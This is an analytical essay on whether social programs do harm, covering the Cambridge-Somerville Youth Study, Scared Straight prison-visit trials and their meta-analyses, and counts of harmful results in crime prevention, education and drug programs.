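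The gap between 107 and 95 men, out of 253 pairs, is about 5 percentage points, and a rough 95% confidence interval runs from 4 points fewer serious offenders in the treated group to 13 points more. So although the 1956 result was null, the data are quite compatible with a large increase in crime and hard to reconcile with a large reduction.

### What McCord found in middle age

McCord later became the study's sole director and spent 1975 to 1979 tracing the men, who were by then in their forties and early fifties. Her team eventually found 98% of them without the internet. In Freakonomics Radio's *When Helping Hurts*, one of her assistants recalls a man whose family said he had died in a car accident in Canada. McCord would not close the case without a document confirming his death, and the assistant eventually found him alive and interviewed him in a bar. His family had disowned him when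 he went to prison.

Comparing the counseled men with the comparison group did not show that the program had helped, although two thirds of the counseled men who answered McCord's questionnaire said it had helped them. Many of the men remembered their counselors warmly, and some said they would have gone to prison without them.

Gottfredson (2010), in *Deviancy training*, summarizes what McCord published in 1978. The last row of the table comes from McCord's 1981 paper.

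| Outcome | Counseled men | Comparison men |
|---|---|---|
| Any criminal conviction | Same number | Same number |
| At least two crimes, among men with a criminal record | 78% | 67% |
| Had died | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| Age at death, among men who had died | Six years younger on average | |
| Had treatment for alcoholism | 7% | 8% |
| Had mental hospital treatment for something other than alcoholism | 8.3% | 8.3% |
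| Diagnosis, among those mental hospital patients | More serious | Less serious |
| Alcoholism, from the men's own answers | Significantly more | |
| Stress-related disease, from the men's own answers | Significantly more | |
| White-collar or professional job | 29% | 43% |
| Any "undesirable outcome" by 1979 | 42% | 32% |

McCord counted an outcome as undesirable if a man had been convicted of a serious crime, had died before age 35, or had been diagnosed with alcoholism, schizophrenia or manic depression. Taken at face value, the last row shows that the program caused an undesirable outcome for about one boy in ten. The odds ratio is about 1.5. Counseled men were also more likely to find their work unsatisfying.

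McCord had expected to find benefits and was so surprised that she started the analysis over. Other people were angry. Northeastern University's *This researcher faced pushback* describes hostile phone calls and strangers shouting at her in public.

Retellings have exaggerated the harm McCord found. Her son, the philosopher Geoffrey Sayre-McCord, told Freakonomics Radio that the counseled men did significantly worse on all seven of her main measures, including crime and length of life. Her 1978 results were more mixed. The two groups had the same number of convicted men and the same death rate, and they gave similar answers about their general satisfaction with life, their leisure and their politics.

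### How good is the evidence of harm?

McCord tested at least fifteen outcomes and found at least six significant differences, all unfavorable to the counseled men. Chance alone should produce only about one significant difference in fifteen tests, and it would be as likely to favor the counseled men as the others. Testing many outcomes therefore does not easily explain the results by itself, but it might explain part of them, because the outcomes are related. Heavy drinkers tend to have worse health, worse jobs and earlier deaths, so a few extra heavy drinkers in one group could produce several of these differences at once.

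A second worry is that three of the harms show up only in part of the sample. The groups had equal numbers of convicted men, deaths and mental hospital patients. McCord found differences within those categories, in how often the convicted men reoffended, how young the men who died were, and how ill the patients were. These comparisons are sensible, but searching through subgroups can turn up differences that are due to chance.

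More of the counseled men became repeat offenders. Among men with criminal records, 78% of those in the counseled group reoffended, compared with 67% in the other group. A lottery does not guarantee that the men who later acquire records will be alike in both groups, but here the two groups had equal numbers of them, so the higher percentage does mean more repeat offenders. However, repeat offending was only one of several reasonable ways to measure crime. By another, the total number of convictions in 1956, the counseled men had done slightly better.

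The 1981 measure has a similar weakness. McCord had already reported that, among the men who died, those who had been counseled died younger. Counting only deaths before 35 picks up that difference, while counting all deaths would have missed it. By a rough calculation that ignores the pairing, chance would produce a gap as large as 42% against 32% about one time in fifty. That would be fairly persuasive if McCord had chosen the measure before seeing any of the data, but it is less persuasive because she chose it afterwards.

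The evidence on jobs is even more limited. In 1978 it came from questionnaires that 113 counseled men and 122 comparison men returned, slightly less than half of each group, so how the rest were doing is unknown.

Critics have also pointed out that the 1978 analysis ignored the pairs. McCord had not yet found 26 of the men, but she kept their matches in the analysis. Zimmerman, Welsh and Zane argue that she should have removed the matches too, because otherwise the two groups can become less comparable as men go missing. They are right in principle, but keeping the matches probably made little difference. The missing men were few and almost evenly divided, 12 from the counseled group and 14 from the other. In 1981 McCord analyzed 241 intact pairs and still found harm.

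The random assignment was also less tidy than the usual account of one coin toss per pair. Welsh and colleagues list two breaches. The staff matched eight boys after the program had begun, so these boys were not randomly assigned to it, and they placed 40 boys in the same group as a brother. Together these boys were 7.4% of the original 650. Gottfredson also found in the study's first report that only 12 pairs had their own coin toss. The staff arranged most of the others into about 45 sets, typically of eight or nine pairs, and one toss per set assigned a whole column of boys, one from each pair, to the program. The trial therefore had fewer than 60 independent tosses instead of 325, which made unequal groups more likely.

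### The boys who left in 1942

The 1942 cut is a more serious problem, and it would tend to make the program look harmful. Welsh and colleagues say that the staff considered how cooperative each boy was, how much work the counselor had already put in, and how far away the family lived. Gottfredson reports that they dropped boys with "relatively few needs" but none rated "difficult". Either way, the staff chose which pairs to drop based on the counseled boys, whom they had been observing for several years. When they dropped a counseled boy, they also dropped his match, regardless of how the match was doing.

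Dropping whole pairs can make the groups less comparable even though they stay the same size. Suppose the program had no effect, and 35% of the boys in each group of 325 were heading for a bad outcome. Suppose also that the 72 counseled boys who left included only 15% who were heading for one, because the staff picked boys who were doing well, compared with 35% of their matches. Among the 253 remaining pairs, 41% of the counseled boys and 35% of the others would then have had bad outcomes. The program would appear harmful, and the gap would be more than half as large as the one McCord found. These numbers are invented, and the real bias could be smaller because the matched boys resembled each other, but McCord's analysis doesn't correct for it.

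The boys' backgrounds give some support to this explanation. The first report compared the remaining groups on 20 characteristics from before the program and found no significant differences. Gottfredson re-examined the figures and found that the comparison boys had the advantage on 19 of the 20, though each gap was small. A 19-to-1 split would be very unlikely to arise by chance if the characteristics were unrelated, but it is less surprising because traits such as aggressiveness and emotional adjustment tend to go together.

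A later table of family backgrounds, in *Association of a Crime Prevention Program for Boys With Mortality* (Welsh, Zane and colleagues, 2019), is a little more mixed. The father alone was absent from 31% of the counseled boys' homes and 23% of the others. Fewer of the counseled boys had a father in a professional or white-collar job (10% against 15%), though fewer also had an unemployed father (8% against 19%). The difference in absent fathers may not matter much for crime, because *The Longitudinal‐Experimental Design and the Development and Prevention of Criminal Offending* (Welsh, 2025) reports that several parental practices were strongly associated with serious crime in the study's data, but a father's absence was not. The difference in fathers' occupations is harder to dismiss when the claimed harm is that the counseled boys had less prestigious jobs as adults.

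Only the 1948 follow-up avoids the effects of the cut, because it included all 325 pairs. It found almost no difference between the groups in the number of boys who had appeared in court. That does not refute McCord, since the youngest were only 14 and many of the later problems could not yet have appeared. But it shows no sign of the large harm that the men seemed to have suffered by middle age.

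### Deaths up to the age of 92

Welsh took over the study about a decade ago and examined whether the early deaths began a lasting pattern. By the end of 2017, 72 years after the program, the team had confirmed that 446 of the 506 men were dead and 42 were alive. They dropped every pair that included a man they could not trace, which left 235 pairs. In those pairs, 220 counseled men and 210 comparison men had died, a relative risk of 1.05 with a 95% confidence interval from 0.99 to 1.11. The groups also did not differ significantly in deaths before 40 or in deaths from causes such as accidents, suicide and alcohol.

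Welsh and colleagues concluded that the harmful effect on mortality had not persisted. In a commentary, *The need for long-term follow-ups of delinquency prevention experiments*, Farrington and Hawkins (2019) suggested that the earlier harms may have been rather weak, judging by their size and statistical significance.

Nearly nine in ten of the men had died, so counting deaths was a poor way to tell whether one group died sooner. The researchers therefore also compared how quickly the men died. At any given time, the counseled men's risk of death was about 18% higher than the other group's, with an interval from 2% lower to 41% higher. That range includes no effect, but also a harm that most people would consider serious, so the old-age data do not show that the program was safe. All three relative risks were also in the direction of harm.

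If more of the counseled men died before 35, later deaths don't change that. But the new figures show that the result depends heavily on the cutoff age. By age 40, the difference was 18 deaths against 14, which chance could easily produce. The researchers did not report a comparison at 35, so they did not test McCord's result directly.

The study as a whole gives good reason to think that years of friendly, professional attention did not greatly reduce crime, and weaker reason to think that the attention did harm. McCord's results all point toward harm, which is hard to ignore. But the groups she compared may have been unequal since 1942, and the official records look worst for the program when she asked narrower questions.

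### If the program did harm, how?

McCord first proposed four explanations:

- The counselors' values may have clashed with those of the boys' families and left the boys with lasting inner conflict.
- The boys may have come to depend on help and resented losing it.
- The program may have raised hopes that adult life then disappointed.
- The boys may have learned to see themselves as people who needed help.

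She could test these only loosely, using questionnaires from thirty years later. She found some support for the third, because counseled men were more likely to be dissatisfied with their jobs and marriages. But men with worse jobs would have reason to dislike them even if counseling had not raised their expectations. In *Examining the Iatrogenic Effects of the Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study* (2016), Zane, Welsh and Zimmerman reconsidered the leading explanations using newer theories of child development.

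By then McCord had come to favor a different explanation. In 1999 she and two colleagues, Thomas Dishion and François Poulin, studied the boys whom counselors had sent to summer camp. At camp, unlike in the rest of the program, boys spent long hours together with little supervision and could impress one another by boasting about breaking rules. Psychologists call this deviancy training. Boys who went to camp once did no worse than their matches, but Gottfredson reports that those who went more than once were about ten times as likely as their matches to have bad outcomes.

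If the camps did the damage, the counseling itself may have been harmless. The pattern also makes some sense, since a boy who went every summer had more time to learn from the others, though nobody recorded what the boys said to each other at camp. But counselors chose who went to camp after the coin tosses, and they may have sent the boys they were most worried about, particularly for a second summer. A boy's match had resembled him at the start of the study, but the two could have been very different by then. McCord and her colleagues acknowledged this possibility. They checked whether the campers had looked more troubled from the beginning, and found that the staff had predicted delinquency for 41% of those who ever went to camp and 33% of those who never did, a difference that was not significant. They did not report the figure for boys who went more than once, so this check doesn't settle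 the matter.

The same objection applies to Sayre-McCord's remark that boys who spent longer in the program did worse. In medicine, greater harm at a larger dose is often a sign of a real effect. But here the staff decided who stayed, and they released the boys who were doing well before the others.

Gottfredson's own research offers a rough parallel. In the early 1980s she evaluated a program in Charleston, South Carolina, that gave struggling students individual tutoring and counseling, again about twice a month. A lottery divided 1,161 students between the program and a comparison group. The program helped with school, and 76% of its twelfth graders graduated, compared with 42% of those in the comparison group. But students in the program reported more drug involvement, and problem behavior was higher among them in six of the seven schools. This is also weak evidence, because the drug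 result was the only significant one among seven measures of problem behavior. Still, the study makes it slightly more plausible that individual help can improve one part of a young person's life and make another worse.

Welsh and colleagues said in 2022 that they were collecting the men's lifetime criminal records, which may give a better answer about Cambridge-Somerville. Welsh's 2025 overview still relied on crime data from the men's middle age, and it still favored the view that the boys had led one another astray. Lifetime records will count offenses more fully, but if they cover only the 253 pairs, they will have the same possible bias from 1942 as McCord's results. The most useful addition would be the 72 pairs who left that year. They too were mostly assigned at random, so comparing all 325 pairs would show how much of the apparent harm came from the program and how much from the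 decision about whom to drop.

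## Do prison visits meant to scare young people increase crime?

Cambridge-Somerville was a single trial, so the harm it found is hard to confirm. Prison visits are a better test of whether programs backfire, because American researchers published nine trials of them between 1967 and 1992. Courts and youth agencies sent teenagers who were in trouble, or seemed headed for it, to visit adult prisons, hoping to frighten them away from crime. The visits very probably failed to reduce crime, and they probably increased it in the first months afterwards. The size of the increase is much less certain.

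### The program and the film

The best-known program began in 1975, when men serving life sentences in a New Jersey prison started holding sessions for visiting teenagers. *Scared Straight and Other Juvenile Awareness Programs for Preventing Juvenile Delinquency* (Petrosino, Turpin-Petrosino and colleagues, 2013) describes sessions of about three hours in which the prisoners confronted the teenagers and told them often exaggerated stories of rape and murder. The idea came from deterrence theory, which holds that people commit fewer crimes if they expect punishment to be certain and severe. A visit could make prison seem more severe, but it taught teenagers nothing about how likely the police were to catch them.

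The 1979 television documentary *Scared Straight!*, which made the program famous, reported that 16 of 17 delinquents (94%) had stayed out of trouble for three months after their visit. The film had no comparison group, but a later trial of the same program did. In that trial, 89% of the teenagers who did not visit the prison had no new offense on record even after six months. At that rate, about 15 of the film's 17 teenagers would have stayed out of trouble without a visit. The two groups are not fully comparable, because about half of the trial's teenagers had no criminal record. Still, 94% is roughly what one might expect if the program had no effect.

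Officials in more than 30 places copied the program, and versions appeared in Australia, Britain, Canada and Norway. It was cheap (one Maryland version cost less than a dollar per visitor), and it gave prisoners a way to do some good.

### What the trials found

Petrosino's team wrote their review for the Campbell Collaboration, an international network that publishes systematic reviews of social programs. It covers all nine trials, with 946 participants, almost all of them boys. Cochrane published the same review as *'Scared straight' and other juvenile awareness programs for preventing juvenile delinquency*, so the two are not independent evidence. Each trial compared visitors with similar teenagers who received no program. Seven trials reported what share of each group reoffended, so the reviewers could combine their results.

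| Trial | Participants | Reoffended after a visit | Reoffended without one | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, 1967 | 60 | 43% | 17% | 3.75 (1.11 to 12.67) |
| Illinois, 1979 | 161 | 17% | 12% | 1.51 (0.61 to 3.77) |
| Michigan, 1979 | 227 | About equal | About equal | 1.05 (0.54 to 2.07) |
| Virginia, 1981 | 80 | 41% | 39% | 1.09 (0.44 to 2.66) |
| Texas, 1981 | 79 | 36% | 28% | 1.48 (0.57 to 3.83) |
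| New Jersey, 1982 | 81 | 41% | 11% | 5.45 (1.65 to 18.02) |
| California, 1983 | 108 | 81% | 67% | 2.09 (0.86 to 5.09) |

The rates vary so much partly because the trials measured different things. For example, the Illinois trial counted any contact with the police, while the California trial counted arrests over a full year among boys, most of whom had already been arrested several times.

All seven odds ratios are above 1, though two only barely. If the visits had no effect, each trial would be about as likely to show less crime among the visitors as more, and all seven would show more only about once in 128 tries. The two trials that the reviewers could not pool also showed no sign of a benefit. The Kansas researchers found no difference between the groups, and in Mississippi the young people who visited averaged 1.32 offenses over the next year, compared with 1.25 for those who did not.

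### How large is the combined effect?

Petrosino's team combined the seven trials in two ways. The random-effects method, which allows the true effect to differ from place to place, gave an odds ratio of 1.72 (95% interval 1.13 to 2.62). The fixed-effect method, which assumes the same true effect everywhere, gave a slightly lower ratio, which the reviewers report as 1.68 in their text and 1.64 in their figure. Recombining the seven results with the standard weights gives 1.64, but the difference is too small to matter.

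If 30% of a group would have reoffended without the visits, an odds ratio of 1.7 means that about 42% reoffend after them. That is 40% more offenders, not 70% more, because the ratio multiplies the odds, which rise from 0.43 (30 to 70) to 0.73. The visits would then create about one extra offender for every eight visitors. The ends of the interval correspond to 33% and 53% of the group reoffending.

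Experts also get this conversion wrong. *Prison Awareness Programmes* (Gaffney, Jolliffe and White, 2021), a report for a British funder, converts the odds ratio of 1.72 into a 45.8% increase in offending, assuming that half of the teenagers would have offended anyway. But under that assumption, the share who offend would rise from 50% to 63%, an increase of about a quarter.

The combined result is statistically significant, although only the first Michigan trial and the New Jersey trial were significant on their own. The individual trials were small. A trial would need about 250 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 42%, and the largest of these had 227 people altogether. If the visits had that effect everywhere, trials of these sizes would on average produce about two significant results out of seven, which is how many there were. Combining the trials makes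 a real effect easier to detect because chance errors push some results up and others down, so they partly cancel.

### Could the trials share a mistake?

Combining trials does not remove an error they share, and the most worrying possible error is a flaw in how staff assigned teenagers to the groups. Most of the reports do not explain how the random assignment worked or who could predict it. Staff who believed in the visits would want the most troubled teenagers to go. If they steered those teenagers into the program, it would look harmful even if it had no effect.

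Something like this may have happened in New Jersey. Several of the 11 agencies that referred teenagers broke the random assignment (Petrosino and colleagues say three in one place and six in another). As a result, 50% of the visitors had a prior record, compared with 40% of the comparison group. Among teenagers from the agencies that followed the rules, 31% of the visitors and 17% of the others reoffended, a gap about half as large as in the full trial. When the reviewers left New Jersey out, the combined odds ratio fell from 1.72 to 1.47, with an interval from 1.03 to 2.11. In the example above, 39% of visitors would then reoffend instead of 42%. The lower estimate is better because it doesn't depend on a trial with a known flaw.

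However, the overall result depends heavily on the first Michigan trial. Its figures correspond to 12 reoffenders among 28 visitors and 5 among 30 other boys, and one more reoffender in the comparison group would have made that trial's result nonsignificant. Without the first Michigan trial and the New Jersey trial, the other five give an odds ratio of about 1.35, with an interval from 0.92 to 1.96, so they could not establish harm by themselves.

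But it would be hard to justify dropping the Michigan trial except because of its result. It was the only one of the nine whose assignment procedure the reviewers rated adequate, and the people who checked the boys' records did not know who had gone on the visits. Its main weakness is that nobody reported whether the two groups were alike at the start.

Michigan's second trial is probably biased in the other direction. Many of the teenagers who were supposed to visit the prison never turned up, and the researchers left them out of the analysis. Teenagers who miss appointments are probably in more trouble than those who keep them, so leaving them out would make the program look better than it was. Without this trial, the combined odds ratio is 1.96.

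Two evaluators of a similar program in Oklahoma objected more generally that if a two-hour visit cannot perform the miracle of stopping bad behavior, it is "extremely simplistic" to claim that it can perform the miracle of causing it. This is a fair argument against a very large effect. Most programs that last for months change outcomes by only a few percentage points, so it would be surprising if an afternoon in prison turned one visitor in eight into an offender. The more striking results may also have been easier to publish. The two trials that appeared in a book or journal have odds ratios of 5.45 and 2.09, while four of the five from unpublished reports and dissertations fall between 1.05 and 1.51. The true odds ratio may therefore be well below 1.7. But the trials' evaluators are unlikely to have gone looking for harm, since in Michigan and California the agencies running the programs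 reported the bad results themselves.

Nobody knows how the visits would cause crime, because the trials did not collect the data needed to find out. Gaffney and her coauthors mention two possibilities. The sessions may distress children who have already suffered abuse, and troubled teenagers who are brought together may influence one another, as may have happened at the Cambridge-Somerville summer camps. Harshness alone does not obviously explain the results. In Michigan's first trial, the boys toured a reformatory twice, and the report mentions no confrontation with prisoners, yet the result was among the worst. In Texas, boys spent 13 hours living as inmates, with a haircut and physical labor, and the estimated harm was much smaller.

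### A newer review finds no clear effect

van der Put, Boekhout van Solinge and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of Awareness Programs on Juvenile Delinquency*, searched for studies up to October 2017 and found no trial more recent than 1992. They did add four older studies, three of which had not assigned teenagers at random. They also used every result that each study reported, including later follow-ups and teenagers' own accounts of their offending, whereas the Campbell review took only the first official result from each trial.

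The newer review estimated an average effect on delinquency of −0.019 standard deviations, where a negative number means more crime. The interval runs from −0.211 to 0.172, so this is a null result. In odds ratios, where a number above 1 means more crime, the interval runs from about 0.73 to 1.47. The result is therefore compatible with a modest benefit, but also with as much harm as the Campbell review found when it left out the New Jersey study.

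The two reviews' findings are more similar than they appear. For the first six months after a visit, van der Put and colleagues estimated an effect of −0.272, which means more offending and corresponds to an odds ratio of about 1.6. Their overall average is near zero because the later results, at 0.171, point to less offending. Neither figure is statistically significant on its own, but the difference between them is. Van der Put and colleagues suggest that visits may improve attitudes first and behavior only later. Attitudes toward delinquency did improve, by 0.46 standard deviations in the three studies that measured them.

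However, the evidence for a delayed benefit is poor, and weaker than the evidence for early harm. The later figure averages 17 estimates. Six come from the Virginia trial, which had lost 42% of its participants by nine months and 55% by twelve, and another six come from two studies without random assignment. The California study is more reliable because it lost track of only one participant. Its visitors had better attitudes than the comparison group on all eight measures, but a year later more of them had been arrested.

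Official advice is against these visits whichever review it relies on. Gaffney's team judged the Campbell review more reliable but used the newer one for their headline estimate. The Youth Endowment Fund, which they wrote for, still tells people in *Prison awareness programmes* not to pay for programs that take children into prisons. The US Justice Department's CrimeSolutions website rates the visits "Ineffective", which understates the finding in its own summary that they increase the odds of offending.

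### Why almost everyone liked the visits

In the Illinois trial, the participants, parents and teachers surveyed unanimously supported the prison tours, and the prisoners were enthusiastic too. Yet 17% of the teenagers who went on the tours later had contact with the police, compared with 12% of those who did not go. That difference is too small to establish harm, but the trial showed no benefit.

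It was reasonable for people to approve of the tours. Of every 100 visitors, 83 had no further contact with the police, and their parents could easily credit the tour. If the tours did cause the difference, they harmed about five visitors in 100, but nobody could have told those five from the twelve who would have got into trouble anyway. For the same reason, McCord could learn little from the gratitude of many Cambridge-Somerville men about whether counseling had helped them. Approval is useful for finding out whether people will attend a program, but people can approve of a program that backfires as much as one that works.

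Approval also helped the visits survive. After the California trial went badly, officials ended the evaluation but kept the program, which continued to rely on testimonials from prisoners and visitors. The Illinois researchers had concluded that anyone would be "ill advised" to continue or expand the tours, but in 2003 the state's governor signed a law requiring Chicago's public schools to set up prison tours for students at risk of committing crimes. Petrosino and colleagues report that people who find their review online still write to ask how to get a child into the program.

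Television also promoted the visits. A 1999 sequel to the film reported that 10 of 12 visitors had stayed out of trouble for three months, again without a comparison group. By 2011 the cable channel A&E was showing *Beyond Scared Straight*, which became its highest-rated series ever. The Appeal, a criminal justice news site, reports that activists petitioned A&E to cancel the series and that *Saturday Night Live* was still parodying the sessions in its 50th anniversary celebration.

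Arnold Shapiro, who produced both the original film and the A&E series, objected that the trials were old and that the program had changed a lot since. Petrosino's team replied correctly that the results had not improved between 1967 and 1983, but that is weak evidence about programs in 2011. Shapiro was right that nobody has tested the modern versions. But the newer review found no significant difference between confrontational programs and gentler, more educational ones, though it had too few studies to detect a difference unless it was large. In the Netherlands, former prisoners now visit schools instead, and neither review found a controlled study of that approach.

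A new trial could settle the question, but it would be hard to fund. Government agencies have little reason to spend scarce research money testing a program that most experts consider useless or harmful.

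## How often do evaluations find harm?

Criminologists remember the Cambridge-Somerville study and the prison visits because they turned out badly, so such cases can't show how often programs backfire. Calculating that rate requires the total number of evaluations that could have found harm. In the largest count of this kind, which covers crime prevention, 3.4% of results were significantly harmful. In other counts, the figure is a quarter or a third. Much of the difference comes from how each count defines harm.

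### The crime-prevention count

*When crime prevention harms* (Welsh and Rocque, 2014) drew on 15 systematic reviews from the Campbell Collaboration. The reviews covered 574 studies, with 645 estimates of a program's effect on crime. Of these, 232 (36.0%) were desirable, 391 (60.6%) were null and 22 (3.4%) were harmful. Each harmful estimate came from a different study, so about one study in 26 found harm.

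An estimate counted as harmful only if the program group offended significantly more than the comparison group. Welsh and Rocque used each study's latest follow-up and, if it had one, its overall measure of crime. Every study had a comparison group, but many did not assign people at random.

| Type of program | Estimates | Desirable | Null | Harmful | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prison visits | 7 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 29% |
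| Home visits after domestic violence calls | 15 | 1 | 12 | 2 | 13% |
| Boot camps | 43 | 4 | 34 | 5 | 12% |
| Drug treatment in prison | 55 | 27 | 24 | 4 | 7% |
| Drug courts | 154 | 71 | 78 | 5 | 3% |
| Anti-bullying programs | 82 | 34 | 47 | 1 | 1% |
| Mentoring | 20 | 7 | 13 | 0 | 0% |
| Early family and parent training | 55 | 21 | 34 | 0 | 0% |
| Cognitive behavioral therapy for offenders | 57 | 17 | 40 | 0 | 0% |
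| Six other types | 157 | 50 | 104 | 3 | 2% |
| All | 645 | 232 | 391 | 22 | 3.4% |

In this count, desirable results outnumbered harmful ones by more than ten to one. If Forrester was right that people tend to push a social system's sensitive points the wrong way, harmful results should be more common than desirable ones, so the count is strong evidence against his claim for programs of this kind, at least in the short run. It can't test his warning that policies which help at first do damage later, because most evaluations of crime prevention follow people for only 6 or 12 months.

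Harmful results were also more common in some kinds of program than in others. Prison visits, boot camps and the home visits produced 9 harmful results and only 5 desirable ones, while the other programs produced 13 harmful results and 227 desirable ones. Forrester's description fits a few kinds of program quite well but most kinds badly.

A zero in the table doesn't prove that a type of program is safe. If the true rate of harmful results in mentoring evaluations were 5%, a set of 20 would still contain none about a third of the time. The zeros are more convincing together, because seven of the 15 types had no harmful results in a combined 251 estimates.

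One harmful result also doesn't show that a type of program is dangerous. Drug courts, which supervise offenders through treatment, had as many harmful results as boot camps, but they had 71 desirable ones and reduced reoffending by 12% on average. Welsh and Rocque don't treat a single harmful estimate as proof that a program did harm, and they note that ten of the 22 studies found null or positive effects on other outcomes.

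### How solid are the 22 harmful results?

Only three of the 22 came from randomized trials. Two tested prison visits, including the New Jersey trial in which agencies broke the random assignment. The third tested an anti-bullying program in Texas elementary schools. In the other 19 studies, the people in the program may have been more likely to reoffend from the start than the comparison group, for example because a judge sent the heaviest drug users to a drug court.

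Weak designs don't necessarily exaggerate harm, though. Welsh and Rocque don't report how many of the 574 studies were randomized, but if about 86% were not, harmful results were just as common in randomized trials as in the rest. Weak designs can also hide harm, as when a judge sends the most promising offenders to the drug court.

A program can also appear harmful because of how harm is measured. The home visits followed reports of domestic violence and were meant partly to offer victims help. If the visits also made victims more willing to call the police the next time, recorded violence would rise even if actual violence did not.

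Fifteen of the 22 harmful results appeared only in dissertations and unpublished government reports, while the other seven appeared in journals or books. This fits McCord's warning that harmful results often go unreported, but it is weaker evidence than it seems, because Welsh and Rocque don't say what share of all 574 studies was unpublished.

### What the count leaves out

The 22 do not include the Cambridge-Somerville study or the Adolescent Transitions Program, another well-known case of apparent harm. None of the 15 reviews had included either, and Welsh and Rocque thought it unwise to add famous failures afterwards. They were right, since adding cases because they are known to have gone badly would bias the rate upward. Cambridge-Somerville might not have counted as harmful anyway, because its two groups had the same number of convicted men.

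The rule about follow-ups removed at least one other result. In a Montréal program for disruptive boys, mothers in the program group reported more delinquency three years later than mothers in the comparison group. Teachers and the boys did not, and longer follow-ups found no harm. Using the latest result is sensible for judging a program's lasting effect, but it means a program that did temporary harm can be counted as null or even desirable.

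Welsh and Rocque also left out 19 of the 34 reviews in the Campbell crime library. Four were not about programs, three did not measure crime, one had studies without comparison groups, and another gave too little information about its studies. That last one appears to have been a review of formal court processing for juveniles. Pappas and Dent, in a 2021 survey of 48 reviews of programs for young offenders, cite it as one of several that found more reoffending. Including it might have raised the harmful share.

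The other ten excluded reviews would probably have lowered the rate of harm. They covered programs that change places, such as city centers and public housing, instead of individuals. *Crime place policy and politics* (2024) examined 17 reviews of such programs and found that the large majority meaningfully reduced crime without pushing much of it into nearby areas. These results are averages, so a few projects may still have done harm, but a high rate of harm is unlikely.

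Welsh and Rocque argue that their sample is fairly representative because about two thirds of the reviews and three fifths of the harmful studies involved the justice system. But this shows only that the harmful studies resemble the sample they came from, not that the sample resembles crime prevention as a whole, let alone job training or schooling.

Nobody seems to have repeated the count since 2014, although many more trials now exist. Mostly the same programs are still suspected of causing harm. *Evidence-based policy in a new era of crime and violence prevention* (Welsh, Zane and Mears, 2024) describes research suggesting that boot camps, and closer supervision without extra support, don't work or may do harm.

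### Counting every result in the wrong direction

A looser rule is to count any estimate in the wrong direction, even if it is not statistically significant. Lipsey's *Juvenile Delinquency Treatment* (1992) reviewed 443 studies of programs meant to prevent or reduce offending by people under 21. According to a US government bulletin, OJJDP's *Treatment Programs for Juvenile Delinquents*, the program group did better than the comparison group in 64.3% of the studies and worse or the same in the other 35.7%. That 35.7% is about ten times the share that Welsh and Rocque found harmful in a similar field.

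Most of those bad results could be due to chance rather than backfires. On average in Lipsey's review, 45% of the treated young people reoffended, compared with 50% of the others. If every program had exactly that effect and every study had 100 people in each group, the program group would still do worse or the same in about a quarter of the studies by chance, but fewer than one study in 200 would find statistically significant harm. The 36% figure is higher, so either many of the studies had fewer than 100 people per group or some of the programs really did increase crime.

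Department of Justice Canada's *Treating Youth in Conflict with the Law* found similar results when it pooled 176 estimates of how programs for young offenders affected reoffending. The average program reduced reoffending by about 9 percentage points, but the results ranged from a 44-point increase to a 65-point reduction, with a standard deviation of 20 points. If the estimates follow a bell curve, about a third of them show an increase in reoffending. They fit that curve only roughly, because they bunch at small reductions, with about 43 programs reducing reoffending by less than 10 points.

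Eight of the ten types of program in the Canadian review had positive averages. The exceptions were boot camps, which averaged −7 points, and wilderness programs, which averaged −9. These two averages mean little by themselves because they are based on only five and six programs, respectively. But the boot camp result matches Welsh and Rocque's table, in which harmful boot camps slightly outnumbered helpful ones.

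The share of prison-visit trials classed as harmful depends heavily on the counting rule. It is 29% if only significant results count, but 100% by direction alone. A reviewer who pooled the seven trials first and then counted programs would record one harmful program out of one.

### School programs

Education has the largest collection of effect sizes. *Interpreting Effect Sizes of Education Interventions* (Kraft 2020) compiles 1,942 estimates from 747 randomized trials that measured achievement with standardized tests. One estimate in four was zero or negative. The paper also gives percentiles of the effects, in standard deviations, for different kinds of trial, so readers can find the share at or below zero for each kind.

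| Trials | Estimates | Median effect | Worst tenth were at or below | Best tenth were at or above | Share at or below zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,942 | 0.10 | −0.08 | 0.47 | About 25% |
| 100 pupils or fewer | 408 | 0.24 | −0.10 | 0.77 | Just under 20% |
| More than 2,000 pupils | 327 | 0.03 | −0.06 | 0.17 | About 30% |
| Funded by the US Department of Education | 139 | 0.03 | −0.14 | 0.23 | Just over 40% |

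Small trials have results below zero less often than large ones. If both tested equally good programs, chance would produce the opposite pattern, because small trials have noisier results. Kraft suggests two reasons. One is that intensive programs may work better, and researchers can often afford to test them only on a few pupils. The other is publication bias, which also inflated the published results for nudges.

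The federally funded trials are the best check on publication bias, because the department requires researchers to register their plans and report their findings. Just over 40% of the trials' estimates were at or below zero, well above the share in the full collection. Kraft (2023) looks at failures more broadly in *The Effect-Size Benchmark That Matters Most*. He found that 36% of the estimates were below 0.05 standard deviations, and he thinks publication bias hides many more.

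But the 40% figure doesn't measure how many school programs backfire, because with a median effect of only 0.03, many programs with small benefits will produce a negative estimate by chance. Some of the trials also compared two teaching methods with each other. One federal study tested several math textbooks, and the data include the same gap between two of them twice, as +0.17 and as −0.17. The negative figure shows that one textbook was worse than the other, not that pupils learned less math from it than they would have from their usual lessons.

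Large school programs that do harm usually seem to do only a little, so the size of the losses is more reassuring than their number. In trials with more than 2,000 pupils, where chance matters least, a tenth of the estimates were at or below −0.06 and a tenth were at or above 0.17.

### Drug programs and psychotherapy

A rate is harder to find for drug prevention. Welsh and Rocque describe a 2002 review by Werch and Owen that collected 17 studies of substance-abuse programs with harmful effects. These studies show that such programs can do harm, but not how often, because 17 could be a large or tiny share of the studies that looked for it. Many of the 17 also reported good effects, so the same program could count as a success or a backfire depending on which outcome is used to judge it.

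Better figures exist for treating people who already have a drug problem, though they mostly measure crime. Welsh and Rocque's table shows harmful effects in 4 of 55 estimates for drug treatment in prison, 5 of 154 for drug courts, and none of 48 for drug substitution, which replaces an illegal drug with a prescribed one. A treatment's effect on crime can differ from its effect on drug use. For example, a treatment might get people off heroin but look harmful here because its frequent checks catch more of their minor offenses.

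The Canadian review measured drug use directly in 11 of its programs for young offenders. The effects ranged from zero to 0.38 in the desired direction, so none of the programs appeared to increase drug use. This is encouraging but weak evidence that such programs rarely do so. Even if a fifth of them increased drug use, and the trials were accurate enough to show it, a random sample of 11 would include no harmful programs about one time in twelve.

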